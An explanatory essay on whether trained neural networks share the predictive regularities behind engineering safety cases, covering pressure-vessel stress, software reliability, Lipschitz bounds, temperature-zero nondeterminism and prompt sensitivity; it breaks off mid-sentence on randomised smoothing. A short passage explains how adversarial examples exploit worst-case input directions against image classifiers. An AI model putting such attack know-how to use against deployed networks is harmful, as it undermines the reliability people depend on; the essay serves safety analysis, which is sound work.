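# Physical regularities that make engineered systems predictable, and whether trained neural networks have them

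## What lets engineers predict how a structure or machine will behave?

Because matter behaves regularly, engineers can often argue that a bridge, an aircraft or a steel tank is safe before anyone depends on it. Energy is conserved, a slightly heavier load bends a beam slightly further, and steel usually wears out slowly enough for an inspector to notice. A predictive regularity is a fact of this kind that holds for a whole class of systems and lets engineers infer untested behaviour from test results.

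People now also rely on trained neural networks, whose behaviour comes from numbers fitted to data rather than rules a designer wrote. Anyone who has to argue that such a network is safe needs to know whether it has similar regularities.

### The safety case

In many industries, engineers argue that a system is safe by making a safety case. *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (UK Ministry of Defence, 2024) defines this as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into an objective, a scope, evidence and an argument. For a steel tank, the objective might be to keep the yearly chance of rupture below some figure, and the scope might be "air, up to this pressure, indoors". The evidence would include wall measurements and tests of the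 steel, and the argument would explain why that evidence is enough. A safety case starts from the presumption that the system is unsafe.

Safety cases originated in the nuclear industry. In 1957, a plutonium-producing reactor at Windscale, in the north of England, caught fire. The fire led to Britain's first Nuclear Installations Act and a nuclear inspectorate (Nuclear Engineering International, *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation*). *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the formal introduction of safety cases in Britain to 1965, for nuclear plants. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) still requires operators, as a condition of their licence, to have a safety case for any operation that may affect safety and to review it periodically.

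Other industries followed after accidents of their own, including the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea. These industries already had safety standards, but according to Kelly (2011), in *Safety Cases*, designers and operators had claimed safety by satisfying the regulator's prescriptive rules, without systematically explaining why a plant was safe. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence on whether safety cases reduce accidents, though practitioners mostly consider them effective. Researchers disagree about how well the method carries over to AI.

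A safety case always makes claims about more than anyone has observed. The UK Ministry of Defence wants a report before user trials, another before production and another before equipment enters service, so each decision comes before the experience that would settle it. Passing tests is not enough to support these claims. Feakins and colleagues write that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, and that test flights without a crash are only one part of the argument. All the evidence comes from the past, usually from a few units under a few conditions, so engineers need a predictive regularity to connect it to a claim about every unit for decades.

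### A steel vessel under pressure

Suppose an engineer needs to predict whether the wall of a cylindrical steel tank will hold when the compressed air inside is 0.9 megapascals (MPa), or roughly nine atmospheres, above the outside pressure. The tank has an inner radius of 0.5 m and a wall 10 mm thick.

Imagine slicing the tank lengthwise into two half-pipes. Over a length L, the air pushes the halves apart with a force of p × 2rL, the pressure times the area of the flat opening between them. Only two strips of cut steel hold the halves together, each with an area of tL, where t is the wall thickness. If the tank is to stay in one piece, the force in the steel must balance the force of the air. Writing σ for the stress in the steel (force per unit of area), this means 2σtL = 2prL, and so

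σ = pr/t.

Purdue University's *Thin-walled pressure vessels* (2022) gives this standard formula. For the example tank, the stress is 0.9 × 0.5 / 0.01 = 45 MPa. Ordinary structural steel starts to stretch permanently (yields) at about 250 MPa, so this stress is less than a fifth of the yield stress. The stress along the length of the tank is half as large, pr/2t.

The formula also gives the stress at pressures nobody has tested. At 0.73 MPa, for example, the stress is 36.5 MPa. Engineers can also solve the formula for the pressure at which the wall would begin to yield, without damaging a tank. That pressure is about 5 MPa.

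MIT OpenCourseWare's *Structural Design Notes Topic C Pressure Vessel Stress Analysis* compares this simple calculation with the exact solution for a much thicker wall, one-tenth of the inner radius. With the radius measured to the middle of the wall, the simple formula gives a stress of 10.50 times the pressure, against an exact value of 10.52. The main example in these notes is a nuclear reactor vessel with an inner diameter of 4.4 m and walls 220 mm thick around the core. For most purposes engineers treat a sudden rupture of such a vessel as "incredible", and they support that claim with calculations like this one and more detailed versions.

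The formula holds only under certain conditions. Koç University's teaching notes (2023) list several, including that the steel is uniform and still springs back when unloaded, and that the point of interest is far from the ends of the cylinder. Owners have to know where these conditions stop holding. The British safety regulator, HSE, says in *Written schemes of examination* (2012) that owners must show that they know their system's safe operating limits and that the system is safe within them.

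### Five regularities and their limits

Conservation means that the total of certain quantities, such as energy, stays the same. Energy can move or change form but cannot appear from nothing, so a bursting tank of compressed air can release no more energy than the tank and its contents held beforehand, however it fails. An engineer can use that upper limit to work out a safe distance without knowing where the wall will split. The limit is reliable only if the engineer has counted all the stored energy. If oil has leaked into the compressed air, the mixture may burn and release chemical energy that the pressure gauge does not measure.

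Continuity means that a small enough change in input changes the output by as little as one likes. It justifies interpolation, which is filling in values between tested points, and therefore the use of safety margins. To calculate either, an engineer also needs to know how steeply the output can change. For the tank, the slope is r/t, or 50, so an extra 0.1 MPa of pressure adds 5 MPa of stress. If the supplier delivers a wall 10 percent too thin, the stress rises from 45 to 50 MPa, which is still well within the safety margin. This reasoning fails near a threshold. For example, a thin shell with higher pressure outside than inside can hold its shape under a growing load and then buckle suddenly.

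Locality is the property that a part directly affects only its neighbours, so that an engineer can analyse the whole part by part. The domed ends of the tank bend the wall where they join it, which the simple formula ignores. In the analysis that MIT OpenCourseWare gives, this disturbance dies away exponentially and falls to 5 percent of its size at a distance of 3/β from the joint, where

β = [3(1 − ν²) / (R²t²)]^(1/4).

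Here R is the radius to the middle of the wall, and ν, about 0.3 for steel, measures how much the metal narrows when stretched. For the example tank, the distance is about 17 cm. Beyond that, an engineer can nearly ignore the effects of the ends. In a tank 20 cm long, the disturbances from the two ends would overlap and the shortcut would fail.

Gradual degradation means that a system weakens slowly and leaves measurable signs before it fails, so engineers can decide how long to wait between inspections. Suppose a tank's wall is 10 mm thick, must stay at least 8 mm thick, and loses 0.1 mm a year to corrosion. The tank then has 20 years left. The American Petroleum Institute's inspection code, which SAFTENG quotes in *Pressure Vessel Inspection Frequencies*, allows at most half the remaining life or ten years between internal inspections, whichever is shorter, unless a risk-based assessment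 justifies something else. If the corrosion ran twice as fast, the interval would drop to five years. British law relies on the same reasoning. *The Pressure Systems Safety Regulations 2000* (2000) forbid anyone to operate a system without a written scheme for periodic examination, and the insurer Aviva says the examiner must judge whether the system will stay free of danger until the next visit. That judgement makes sense only if nothing drastic happens between visits, but a crack that has grown past a critical length can run through the wall in an instant.

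Parts fail independently when the breakdown of one does not make the breakdown of another more likely. Engineers can then multiply the parts' failure probabilities to find the probability that they all fail. The *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981), a manual for the United States nuclear regulator, gives the example of a pump that fills a tank. A pressure switch stops the pump when the tank is full, and if the switch sticks, a timer relay cuts the power after 60 seconds. Each device fails with a probability of 1 in 10,000, so both fail together with a probability of 1 in 100 million. Engineers can estimate the first figure by testing switches and relays, then use it to calculate the second, which is too small to measure by running tanks.

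The handbook notes that the multiplication is valid only "assuming independence of failures". Suppose instead that whatever disables the switch also disables the timer one time in ten. The chance of losing both is then 1 in 100,000, a thousand times higher than if the failures were independent. When one cause disables both parts, engineers call it a common-cause failure. Shared wiring is an obvious possible cause, but the example leaves out wiring faults to keep the analysis simple.

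### What a large language model is

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its core is a neural network, which turns one list of numbers into another by multiplying and adding, applying a simple nonlinear function to the results, and repeating these steps through many layers. The numbers it multiplies by are called parameters. Buhl and colleagues assume a trillion parameters in their sketch of a safety case for a typical frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time).

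Before the network can work on text, a separate program cuts the text into tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. A model may have a vocabulary of 100,000 or so. Given the tokens so far, the network computes one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a fixed formula turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of token i = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ),

where zᵢ is the score of token i and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose that the text so far is "The tank is" and that the vocabulary has only three tokens, "full", "empty" and "steel", with scores of 2, 1 and 0. The probabilities come out at about 67, 24 and 9 percent. The program then usually samples, which means that it draws one token at random with those odds. It adds the token to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. A page of prose takes several hundred rounds of this.

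The parameters start out as random numbers, and training sets their values. In the first and largest stage, pre-training, the training program feeds the network stretches of existing text and compares its probabilities with the token that came next. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave that token. In the example, the penalty is 0.41 if the next word was "full" and 2.41 if it was "steel". The program uses calculus to find which way to nudge each parameter to make the penalty slightly smaller, nudges them all, and repeats the process many times, without anyone writing down a rule about grammar or steel tanks. The model in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues is pre-trained on text from the web, which takes 10²⁶ arithmetic operations.

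After pre-training, developers fine-tune the model, changing the same parameters in a shorter round of training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a second network learns to predict which answer they prefer. The second network's scores then guide further changes to the model's parameters. Developers check the result mostly by trying the model out.

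Developers also run these models as agents. An ordinary program around the model gives it tools, such as a web browser or a command line. When the model generates text in an agreed format, the program carries it out as an instruction and adds the result to the model's next input. This cycle can repeat hundreds of times without anyone reading the text. A few sampled tokens may determine whether the program deletes a file or sends a payment.

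The people who build a language model have every parameter, and they can compute the scores for any given text by running the network. But each run gives the result for only one text, just as filling the tank to one pressure and reading a strain gauge gives the strain at only that pressure. For the tank, engineers can use a formula and a handful of regularities to predict from that one result what will happen at other pressures, after more years of service, and under combinations of faults that nobody has tried. A safety case for a language model must also cover untried cases, including texts that nobody has written yet, so it matters a good deal whether anything in a trained network makes similar predictions possible.

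## Did ordinary software already lack these regularities?

Ordinary software lacks most of these regularities too, and engineers were writing about the problem decades before large language models existed. In June 1985 the computer scientist David Parnas resigned from a panel advising on the Strategic Defense Initiative, an American plan to shoot down nuclear missiles in flight. He argued that nobody could ever trust the software it would need. *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985), the set of essays he submitted with his resignation letter, starts with the more general question of why software is less reliable than other engineering products.

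### Why software has hidden surprises

Parnas divided engineered systems into analog, discrete and hybrid ones. In an analog system, such as the wall of the steel tank, the parts can settle into infinitely many states, and continuous functions describe their behaviour. Parnas wrote that a system of this kind contains "no hidden surprises". As long as every part stays within its normal operating range, a small change of input produces a correspondingly small change of output. (Strictly, this takes a limit on the slope as well as continuity.)

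The parts of a discrete system have a finite number of stable states, like a switch that is either on or off. Engineers can't use continuity to predict what a switch will do, because it has no states between on and off to interpolate. But before computers, discrete systems had so few states that engineers could test them all. Hybrid systems have both discrete and continuous parts. In a circuit with a few diodes, for example, each diode either conducts or blocks, so an engineer can list the combinations and use continuous mathematics within each one.

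A digital computer is a discrete system with far too many states to test. Parnas explained that its hardware is reliable anyway because it consists largely of many copies of small circuits. For example, a circuit that adds two 32-bit numbers can receive about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ different pairs, and testing them all at a billion a second would take nearly 600 years. But a simple adder is a chain of 32 copies of one small circuit, which adds two binary digits and a carry from its neighbour and so has only eight possible inputs. An engineer who checks those eight cases and the wiring between the copies knows that the whole adder is correct. Parnas noted that design mistakes in hardware usually turn up in the parts that don't repeat.

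Programmers seldom have a good reason to write highly repetitive software. The parts of a program therefore differ from one another, and a reviewer has to understand each part and all the ways the parts can interact. Parnas considered this a fundamental difference from other engineering and did not expect better technology to remove it. In *Software is different*, Beizer (2000) examined twelve assumptions that traditional engineers rarely question and argued that all of them fail for software.

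A trained network repeats the same kinds of arithmetic in layer after layer, so in this respect it may look more like hardware than ordinary software does. But each layer normally has its own fitted parameters, so an engineer can't tell what one layer does by checking another.

### Failures that stress tests miss

Engineers can make a tank's wall thicker than it needs to be, or test the tank at a higher pressure than it will hold in use. Both methods work because the danger grows with a quantity they can identify and measure. If the wall holds at the higher pressure, they have good reason to think it will hold at any lower pressure.

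Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, argue that software normally has no such quantity and fails on "specific, non-obvious combinations of events". *Software for Dependable Systems* (National Research Council, 2007) describes a car whose airbags went off if the driver braked while the radio was on and a rear window was moving. Simulation tools exposed the fault in time to avoid a recall, but braking harder in a test drive would not have revealed it. The fault involved circuits as well as code. Littlewood and Strigini attribute such problems to the complexity of the design, so they argue that building the same functions purely in hardware would usually not help.

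The closest thing to stress in software is probably load, such as the number of users on an operating system at one time. But Littlewood and Strigini say that nobody clearly understands how load affects a computer's behaviour. They accept that "stress testing" helps programmers find bugs, but not that it measures how dependable a program is. They see the same difficulty when a program moves to a new setting. An operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another, and engineers have no way to calculate its reliability at one from its reliability at the other. For the tank, they can calculate the stress at a new pressure with σ = pr/t.

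Software does not wear out either. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, point out that a program contains its faults from the start, and that its failures look random only because the inputs that trigger them arrive at random. An inspector therefore has no gradual wear to measure, such as a thinning wall. Repairs can also introduce new faults. According to Littlewood and Strigini, some large systems eventually reach a stage where the next repair is as likely to make the program worse as better. Engineers also cannot assume that separately written versions of a program will fail independently, because different programmers tend to make mistakes in handling the same difficult inputs.

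### How much a clean test record is worth

Without these regularities, engineers could still try to show that a program is safe by running it for long enough. Whether this works depends on how safe the program has to be. A frequently quoted requirement for airliners is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. At that limit, a single system has roughly a 10 percent chance of causing at least one such failure in 30 years across a fleet of 1,000 aircraft. Littlewood and Strigini consider the requirement reasonable because an aircraft has many critical systems. The official version excludes software faults, an exemption they reject because the rest of the aircraft has to meet the same limit.

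Suppose that a program fails at a constant but unknown rate of λ failures per hour. Its chance of running for t₀ hours without a failure is exp(−λt₀). Suppose also that the testers know nothing about λ and treat every value as equally likely. If they then see t₀ hours without a failure, Bayes' theorem (the rule for updating a belief on evidence) tells them to weight each value of λ by the chance that such a program would have passed the test. Their belief about λ then has the density t₀ exp(−λt₀), where the factor t₀ makes the total probability equal to one. To find the chance that the program survives for a further t hours, they average exp(−λt) over this belief:

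P(no failure for t more hours) = ∫₀^∞ exp(−λt) t₀ exp(−λt₀) dλ = t₀ / (t₀ + t).

When t equals t₀, the result is one half. A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000, but only about one chance in a million of running for another billion. To show that the median time to failure is 10⁹ hours, testers have to watch the program run without failing for that long, which is about 114,000 years.

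Testers who treat every failure rate as equally likely take absurdly high rates as seriously as low ones, and Littlewood and Strigini themselves call this starting point "rather unrealistic". So they also worked backwards from a milder target, asking what someone would have to believe beforehand to conclude, after 1,000 hours without a failure, that a program had an even chance of lasting a million hours. In one of their examples, the person has to believe before the test that the chance is about 46 percent. The test then adds only four percentage points, and the rest of the confidence has to come from something other than the test.

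The same calculation would apply to a steel tank if its owner knew only that it had held for 1,000 hours. But the owner also knows the properties of the steel, the stress in the wall and the margin before it yields. This knowledge gives the owner good grounds for confidence before the test begins, so not all of the confidence has to come from the test. Much of what the predictive regularities contribute to a safety argument is this confidence before testing.

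Littlewood and Strigini looked for similar grounds in software and found weak ones. A company might argue, for instance, that its development method has always produced sufficiently reliable programs. If the method has succeeded n times out of n, and the company had no earlier opinion about it, the expected chance of success next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After eight successes out of eight, the next program still has a one in ten chance of falling short. This calculation also assumes that the new program resembles the old ones, and nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two programs are.

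Finding and removing faults also brings diminishing returns. In the test data that Littlewood and Strigini give for a command and control system, the total running time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up early, which leaves the faults that rarely cause failures. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused errors only about once in 5,000 years of running.

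Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, reached a similar conclusion without relying on anyone's prior beliefs. They considered a system whose chance of failing during a ten-hour mission must be at most one in a billion, which means a mean time to failure of about 10¹⁰ hours. Testers would wait about 1.1 million years, on average, to see one failure if they ran a single copy, and 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once.

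Butler and Finelli's arithmetic allows an exception for slow systems. If a system receives only one input a day and testers can try an input in a tenth of a second, the test could take about 16 months. But a flight-control program handles ten or more inputs a second. They also expected slow systems to need more computing time for each input, which would cancel much of the time saved.

Computers have become much faster since then. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability… – 20 years on* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini accepted that engineers could now simulate very long tests. Other doubts then matter more, such as whether the test equipment is sound and whether the "oracle", the procedure that marks each output right or wrong, can be trusted. Littlewood and Strigini also objected to being credited with a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. They had meant that the limit depends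 on the system and on the evidence people can collect about it.

Software can still be reliable. Littlewood and Strigini cite the Bell telephone switches in the United States, which ran complex software and reportedly met a requirement of at most three minutes of downtime a year, until a large outage in January 1990. Hoare (1996), in *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?*, attributes reliable software to methods much like those of other engineers, including design reviews, targeted tests and the removal of errors from products already in use. The last method is a problem for a safety case because the people who find the errors already depend on the product.

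### Some programs are continuous

Chaudhuri, Gulwani and Lublinerman (2012) reply directly to Parnas in *Continuity and Robustness of Programs*, where they argue that many everyday programs are continuous. They also use a stronger property, Lipschitz continuity. If a program is Lipschitz with constant K, changing its input by some amount changes its output by at most K times that amount.

Chaudhuri and colleagues' simplest example is sorting. Given the list 3, 1, 2, a sorting program returns 1, 2, 3. If the input changes to 3.5, 0.6, 2.2, the output becomes 0.6, 2.2, 3.5. No number in the input or the output moved by more than 0.5. For every list, the numbers in the output move by at most the largest change in the input, so K is 1. This is a little surprising because sorting programs are full of branches, instructions of the form "if this is true, do A, otherwise do B", where a tiny change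 in input can send the program down a different path. But when two numbers are almost equal, swapping them gives almost the same list as leaving them alone. Chaudhuri and colleagues used this idea to build a mostly automatic method for proving that programs are continuous. It checks that each path is continuous and that the paths agree wherever a small change could switch the program from one to the other.

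A program can be continuous in one output and discontinuous in another. Suppose a route planner is choosing between two roads, one 10.0 km long and the other 10.1 km. If roadworks lengthen the first by 0.2 km, the shortest distance rises by only 0.1 km, but the recommended route switches to the other road.

Other tasks are discontinuous by nature. In the knapsack problem, a program must choose the most valuable set of items that fits within a budget. Suppose the budget is £10 and the only item costs £10 and is worth £100. If the price rises by a penny, the best achievable value falls from £100 to nothing. Every correct program has to make this jump, so better programming cannot remove it. Many useful programs need similar jumps. A password check has to reject near misses, and a pressure switch has to stop the pump completely.

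*Technical Perspective: Proving Programs Continuous*, an introduction to the article, claims that testing works in practice because programmers "naturally strive toward continuity". For example, a square-root function that is right for 10, 100 and 1,000 is probably right in between. This is plausible for a square root, but the introduction gives no measurements of how often it holds for software in general. Chaudhuri and colleagues are more cautious and concede that complete software systems are "rarely continuous". Engineers can therefore use continuity for the parts of a program where someone has proved it, but they cannot assume it as they can with steel.

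### What software engineers use instead

The National Research Council committee concluded that a few tests of a physical product can support wide conclusions because of continuity, while software tests reveal little about the cases that nobody ran. It would not accept even several years of use by millions of people as full coverage. The committee still regarded testing as indispensable, but wanted developers to fill the gap with analysis, which relies on things that people put into software deliberately.

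One of these is a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do. The committee recommends stating how much depends on each property. A railway might tolerate a signal that wrongly shows "stop" once in 10,000 hours, but a wrong "go" only once in 100 million hours. A specification can itself be wrong. When an Airbus landed in heavy winds at Warsaw in 1993, its software met its specification, which kept reverse thrust off until both main landing gears were under compression. The aircraft slid on the wet runway for nine seconds before reverse thrust became available, and it ran off the end into an embankment.

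Designers can also divide a program into modules and restrict how these affect one another, which gives the program some of the locality that steel has naturally. The committee wants each critical property to depend on one small component, or at most a few. Showing that it does is easiest if these components run on separate processors with no shared memory. It is much harder if the modules share memory and are written in a language such as C, in which a mistake in one module can overwrite any other module's data. Reviewers then have to treat even apparently unrelated code as relevant. Parnas also supported modules, but warned that people still cannot foresee every condition that arises when many of them interact.

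People write the code, so other people can read it, reason about it, and sometimes prove that it meets its specification. A proof does for a program roughly what σ = pr/t does for the tank, because it covers every permitted input, including those nobody has tried. In 1985 Parnas had seen proofs only for programs of well under 500 lines. By 2011 Littlewood and Strigini reported better tools, but complained that nobody was recording how often a "proved" property turned out to be false. A proof also applies only to a formal description of the program and its surroundings. Tank designers can make the wall thicker to allow for errors in their model, but programmers usually have no equivalent.

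Where these methods fall short, engineers can rely less on the software. Under draft British guidance from 1991, which Littlewood and Strigini cite, the nuclear industry was never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needed a lower failure rate had to achieve it with separate safety mechanisms.

A trained network mostly lacks these substitutes as well as the physical regularities. Developers can describe the behaviour they want from a language model, but they can't precisely specify a good answer to an arbitrary question. Without that specification, they can't say exactly what a proof should establish, and for many questions testers have no reliable way to judge the answer. Training sets the parameters without anyone assigning jobs to modules, so researchers have to look for any internal structure afterwards. They can inspect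 every parameter, but the parameters are numbers with no stated purpose, unlike the steps a programmer writes.

The ordinary program that carries out an agent's instructions is different, because engineers can specify it, read it and perhaps prove things about it. For example, they could write it to refuse any payment above £100, whatever text the model generates. But they could not write a similar rule to refuse bad advice, because they would first have to specify what bad advice is.

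## Do small changes of input cause small changes in a language model's output?

When the numbers that enter the network at the core of a language model change slightly, the scores that come out usually change slightly too. The finished text can still change completely, because the steps around the network can turn a tiny difference in scores into a different word, which can then change the text that follows. Parnas's point that continuous systems contain no hidden surprises therefore applies to only part of a language model, and even there it depends on how sharply the scores can change when the input changes slightly.

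### Continuity and steepness

Continuity alone doesn't give an engineer a safety margin, because the "small enough" change in its definition may be absurdly small. The usual limit on the slope is the Lipschitz constant, which Chaudhuri and colleagues applied to sorting programs. Written out, it is the smallest number K for which

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ K ‖x − y‖

for every pair of inputs x and y, where the double bars measure size. For the steel tank, K was 50. Some continuous functions have no Lipschitz constant at all. The square root is one of them, because its graph is vertical at zero.

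When one function feeds into another, multiplying their Lipschitz constants gives a bound for the two together. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) uses this rule to bound a whole network layer by layer. If each of 24 layers could double a change, the bound for the network would be 2²⁴, or nearly 17 million. The bound is correct but can be far too high to use, because a real change seldom grows that much. The direction one layer stretches most is usually not the one the next layer stretches most.

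Nearly all large language models are transformers, networks that use an operation called attention to combine information from different places in the text. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* that standard attention has no Lipschitz constant, meaning no upper limit on the ratio of output change to input change, if its inputs can be arbitrarily large. It has one for inputs of limited size, but the bound in *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) grows with the square root of the text's length, so going from 100 tokens to 10,000 would raise it tenfold. On ordinary text in two older models, BERT and GPT-2, the measured ratio grew at about the fourth root of the length, which would mean a threefold rise. Inputs designed to be difficult reached the square-root rate.

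Researchers can also measure the slope at a single point, as Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026) did in *Numerical Instability and Chaos* for the prompt "The capital of France is" in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. The network multiplied a tiny change of input by about 615 in the steepest direction and almost erased it in the flattest. If the slope were at most 615 everywhere near that prompt, an engineer could keep the change in output below 0.01 by keeping the change in input below about 0.00002.

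### Where the jumps enter

A language model replaces each token with its embedding, a fixed list of numbers. The network computes its output scores from the embeddings by adding, multiplying and applying smooth functions, so the scores change continuously with the embeddings. *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (Jones, 2026) notes an exception in mixture-of-experts models, where a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, and a tiny change in the router's input can make it select different ones.

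Computers also round their results. When Islam and colleagues changed an input in increments much finer than the rounding, the output stayed exactly the same for long stretches and then jumped. These jumps were small, and larger ones have other causes.

Users enter tokens rather than embeddings, so they can't enter a text halfway between "now" and "not". Any two different texts are at least some minimum distance apart. Continuity therefore doesn't let an engineer predict the model's output on one text from a test on another. Even for the nearest other text, the engineer would need a bound on the slope, and the available bounds are too loose for a step as large as a whole token.

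The output is also discrete. Before turning the scores into probabilities, the program can divide them by a number called the temperature. A low temperature makes the highest-scoring token more likely, and at temperature zero the program always picks that token. Suppose a model running at temperature zero is writing a report on a tank and has reached "The relief valve is". The token "closed" scores 2.01, "open" scores 2.00, and all the others score far lower, so the program writes "closed". If a slight disturbance swaps the top two scores, the program writes "open", even though neither score has moved by more than 0.01 and the probability of "closed" at temperature 1 has fallen only from 50.25 to 49.75 percent.

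The program then adds that token to the text and runs the network again. One report may continue "closed, so the pressure will hold", and the other "open, so shut off the supply". The network now has different inputs in the two cases, and the texts may never converge. If the model is running as an agent, the surrounding program may carry out different commands, such as deleting a file in one case and keeping it in the other, with no intermediate outcome possible.

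Jumps of this kind happen only when the top scores are nearly tied. If the highest score leads by m, the same token stays on top as long as every score moves by less than m/2. Islam and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on two sets of 100 prompts and found that the top token after the prompt led by an average of 0.62 in one set and 0.54 in the other, comfortably enough to withstand rounding errors. They then constructed a near-tie and moved the input across a grid in steps of 10⁻¹⁰. About 16 percent of pairs of neighbouring grid points gave different tokens. A page of text has hundreds of tokens, and a near-tie can occur at any of them.

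Sampling at a higher temperature restores some continuity, because the probability of each token changes smoothly with the input. But small changes in probability can add up. If the probabilities shift by half a percentage point at each of 500 tokens, the chance that the finished text has some property, such as containing a dangerous instruction, could in theory shift by up to 1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰, or about 92 percentage points. The actual shift would normally be much smaller, but smoothness at each step doesn't guarantee that.

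### The same question at temperature zero

At temperature zero there is no random draw, so the same prompt should always get the same answer. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) tested this on a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters. The prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman", sent 1,000 times, produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". The responses split further after that, and the most common complete text appeared only 78 times.

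The cause was rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change the sum. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which it adds numbers. The text one user receives can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment.

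Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the calculations so that their order no longer depended on the batch size, and all 1,000 texts came out identical. In a separate speed test, the best version of this fix took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a faster version with an average slowdown of about 34 percent. Making a model repeatable helps anyone who has to investigate a failure, but it doesn't make the model continuous, because the answer can still change greatly when the user adds a comma.

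Two different texts may also reach the same answer. Jones ran Qwen2.5-7B on 256 school mathematics problems, once in batches of 16 and once in batches of 8. With ordinary decoding at temperature zero, 2.3 percent of the final answers changed. Three models that write out long reasoning before answering changed 10 to 22 percent of their answers when they sampled their reasoning. For these models, no answer changed on the 477 problems where both runs finished within the length limit, so all 132 changes involved at least one run that reached it. That's fairly reassuring for problems with one correct answer. But when Jones reran one of the models with a higher limit, 17 percent of its answers still changed, so it isn't clear how much raising the limit would help.

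For agents, the steps taken matter as well as the answer. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) compared repeated runs of coding agents at temperature zero. The runs typically diverged after 56 tokens for one model and 32 for another, and some used quite different strategies. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026), however, found that agents mostly used the same tools in the same order across 1,140 runs of six models on 19 tasks. The details they passed to each tool varied, but this variation did not predict failure.

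Whether such details are harmless depends on the task, since the details an agent passes to a tool can include the amount of a payment or the dose of a drug. In *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026), clinical agents handled the same case repeatedly and sometimes issued different orders. The clinical content of the orders matched under most test conditions, but not all.

### Altered images and reworded questions

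Researchers first found in image classifiers that a small change of input can cause a large change in a trained network's output. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy and colleagues (2013) changed photographs so slightly that people could not see the difference, but the networks mislabeled the altered images. Networks with a different design or different training data also mislabeled many of them. People now call such inputs adversarial examples.

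Simple arithmetic suggests how a small change of input can cause a large change of output. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 brightness values, each between 0 and 1. Suppose a network computes a score by multiplying each value by either 0.01 or -0.01 and adding the results. If every value moves by 0.003 in whichever direction raises the score, the score rises by about 4.5. If the values move by the same amount in random directions, most of the effects cancel and the score typically moves by about 0.01. Testers who try random disturbances could therefore conclude the network is very stable, while an attacker who searches for the worst direction finds an effect nearly 400 times larger.

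For language models, researchers have mostly studied ordinary changes of wording and layout. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the formatting of each question, such as capital letters, spacing and the punctuation between fields. They tested 53 tasks with ten randomly chosen formats each. The median gap between the best and worst format was 7.5 percentage points of accuracy, but with LLaMA-2-13B the gap reached 76 points. GPT-3.5, which they tested with 320 formats, had a median gap of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56. A format that worked well for one model often didn't work well for another.

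Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of this apparent sensitivity came from how researchers scored the answers. Sclar and colleagues mainly checked whether the model gave the correct option a higher probability than the other options. A model that would have written the right answer in its own words can fail that check. Hua and colleagues tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates, and compared rigid scoring with scoring by a second language model, which judged whether each answer matched the correct one in meaning. For Gemma-2 on a set of school science questions, the standard deviation of accuracy across templates was 28 percentage points with rigid scoring and 0.5 points with the second model's scoring.

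This is good evidence that average accuracy is steadier than earlier researchers thought, but weaker evidence that individual answers are steady. Hua and colleagues also had people check the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark. For 73 percent of the questions, the answers were either right under all 12 templates or wrong under all 12. About one question in four therefore got both right and wrong answers depending on the wording, though Hua and colleagues count the result as a sign of stability. On a set of very hard science questions, almost half got both. The average can stay flat because gains and losses cancel out. For a safety case that rules out a particular dangerous action, individual answers matter more than the average.

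The dispute is still open, and *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) continues to treat prompt sensitivity as well documented. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, try to explain it using slopes. If x and x′ are the embeddings of two wordings and p is the probability of the next token, then to a first approximation

|log p(x′) − log p(x)| ≤ ‖∇ log p(x)‖ ‖x′ − x‖,

where ∇ log p(x) is the slope at x. This upper limit correlates strongly with an existing measure of prompt sensitivity, so slopes do seem to explain part of it. But the approximation is reliable only for small changes, and a rewording can move the embeddings a long way. Liu and Chu also found that the template around a question typically affects the scores more than the question itself.

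### Randomised smoothing

For image networks, there is a method that gives a real guarantee. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, run a network on many copies of an image, each with different random noise, and take the most common label. Let p be the probability that a noisy copy gets that label, and let σ be the standard deviation of the noise. If someone moves the image by a distance d, the probability of the label can't fall below

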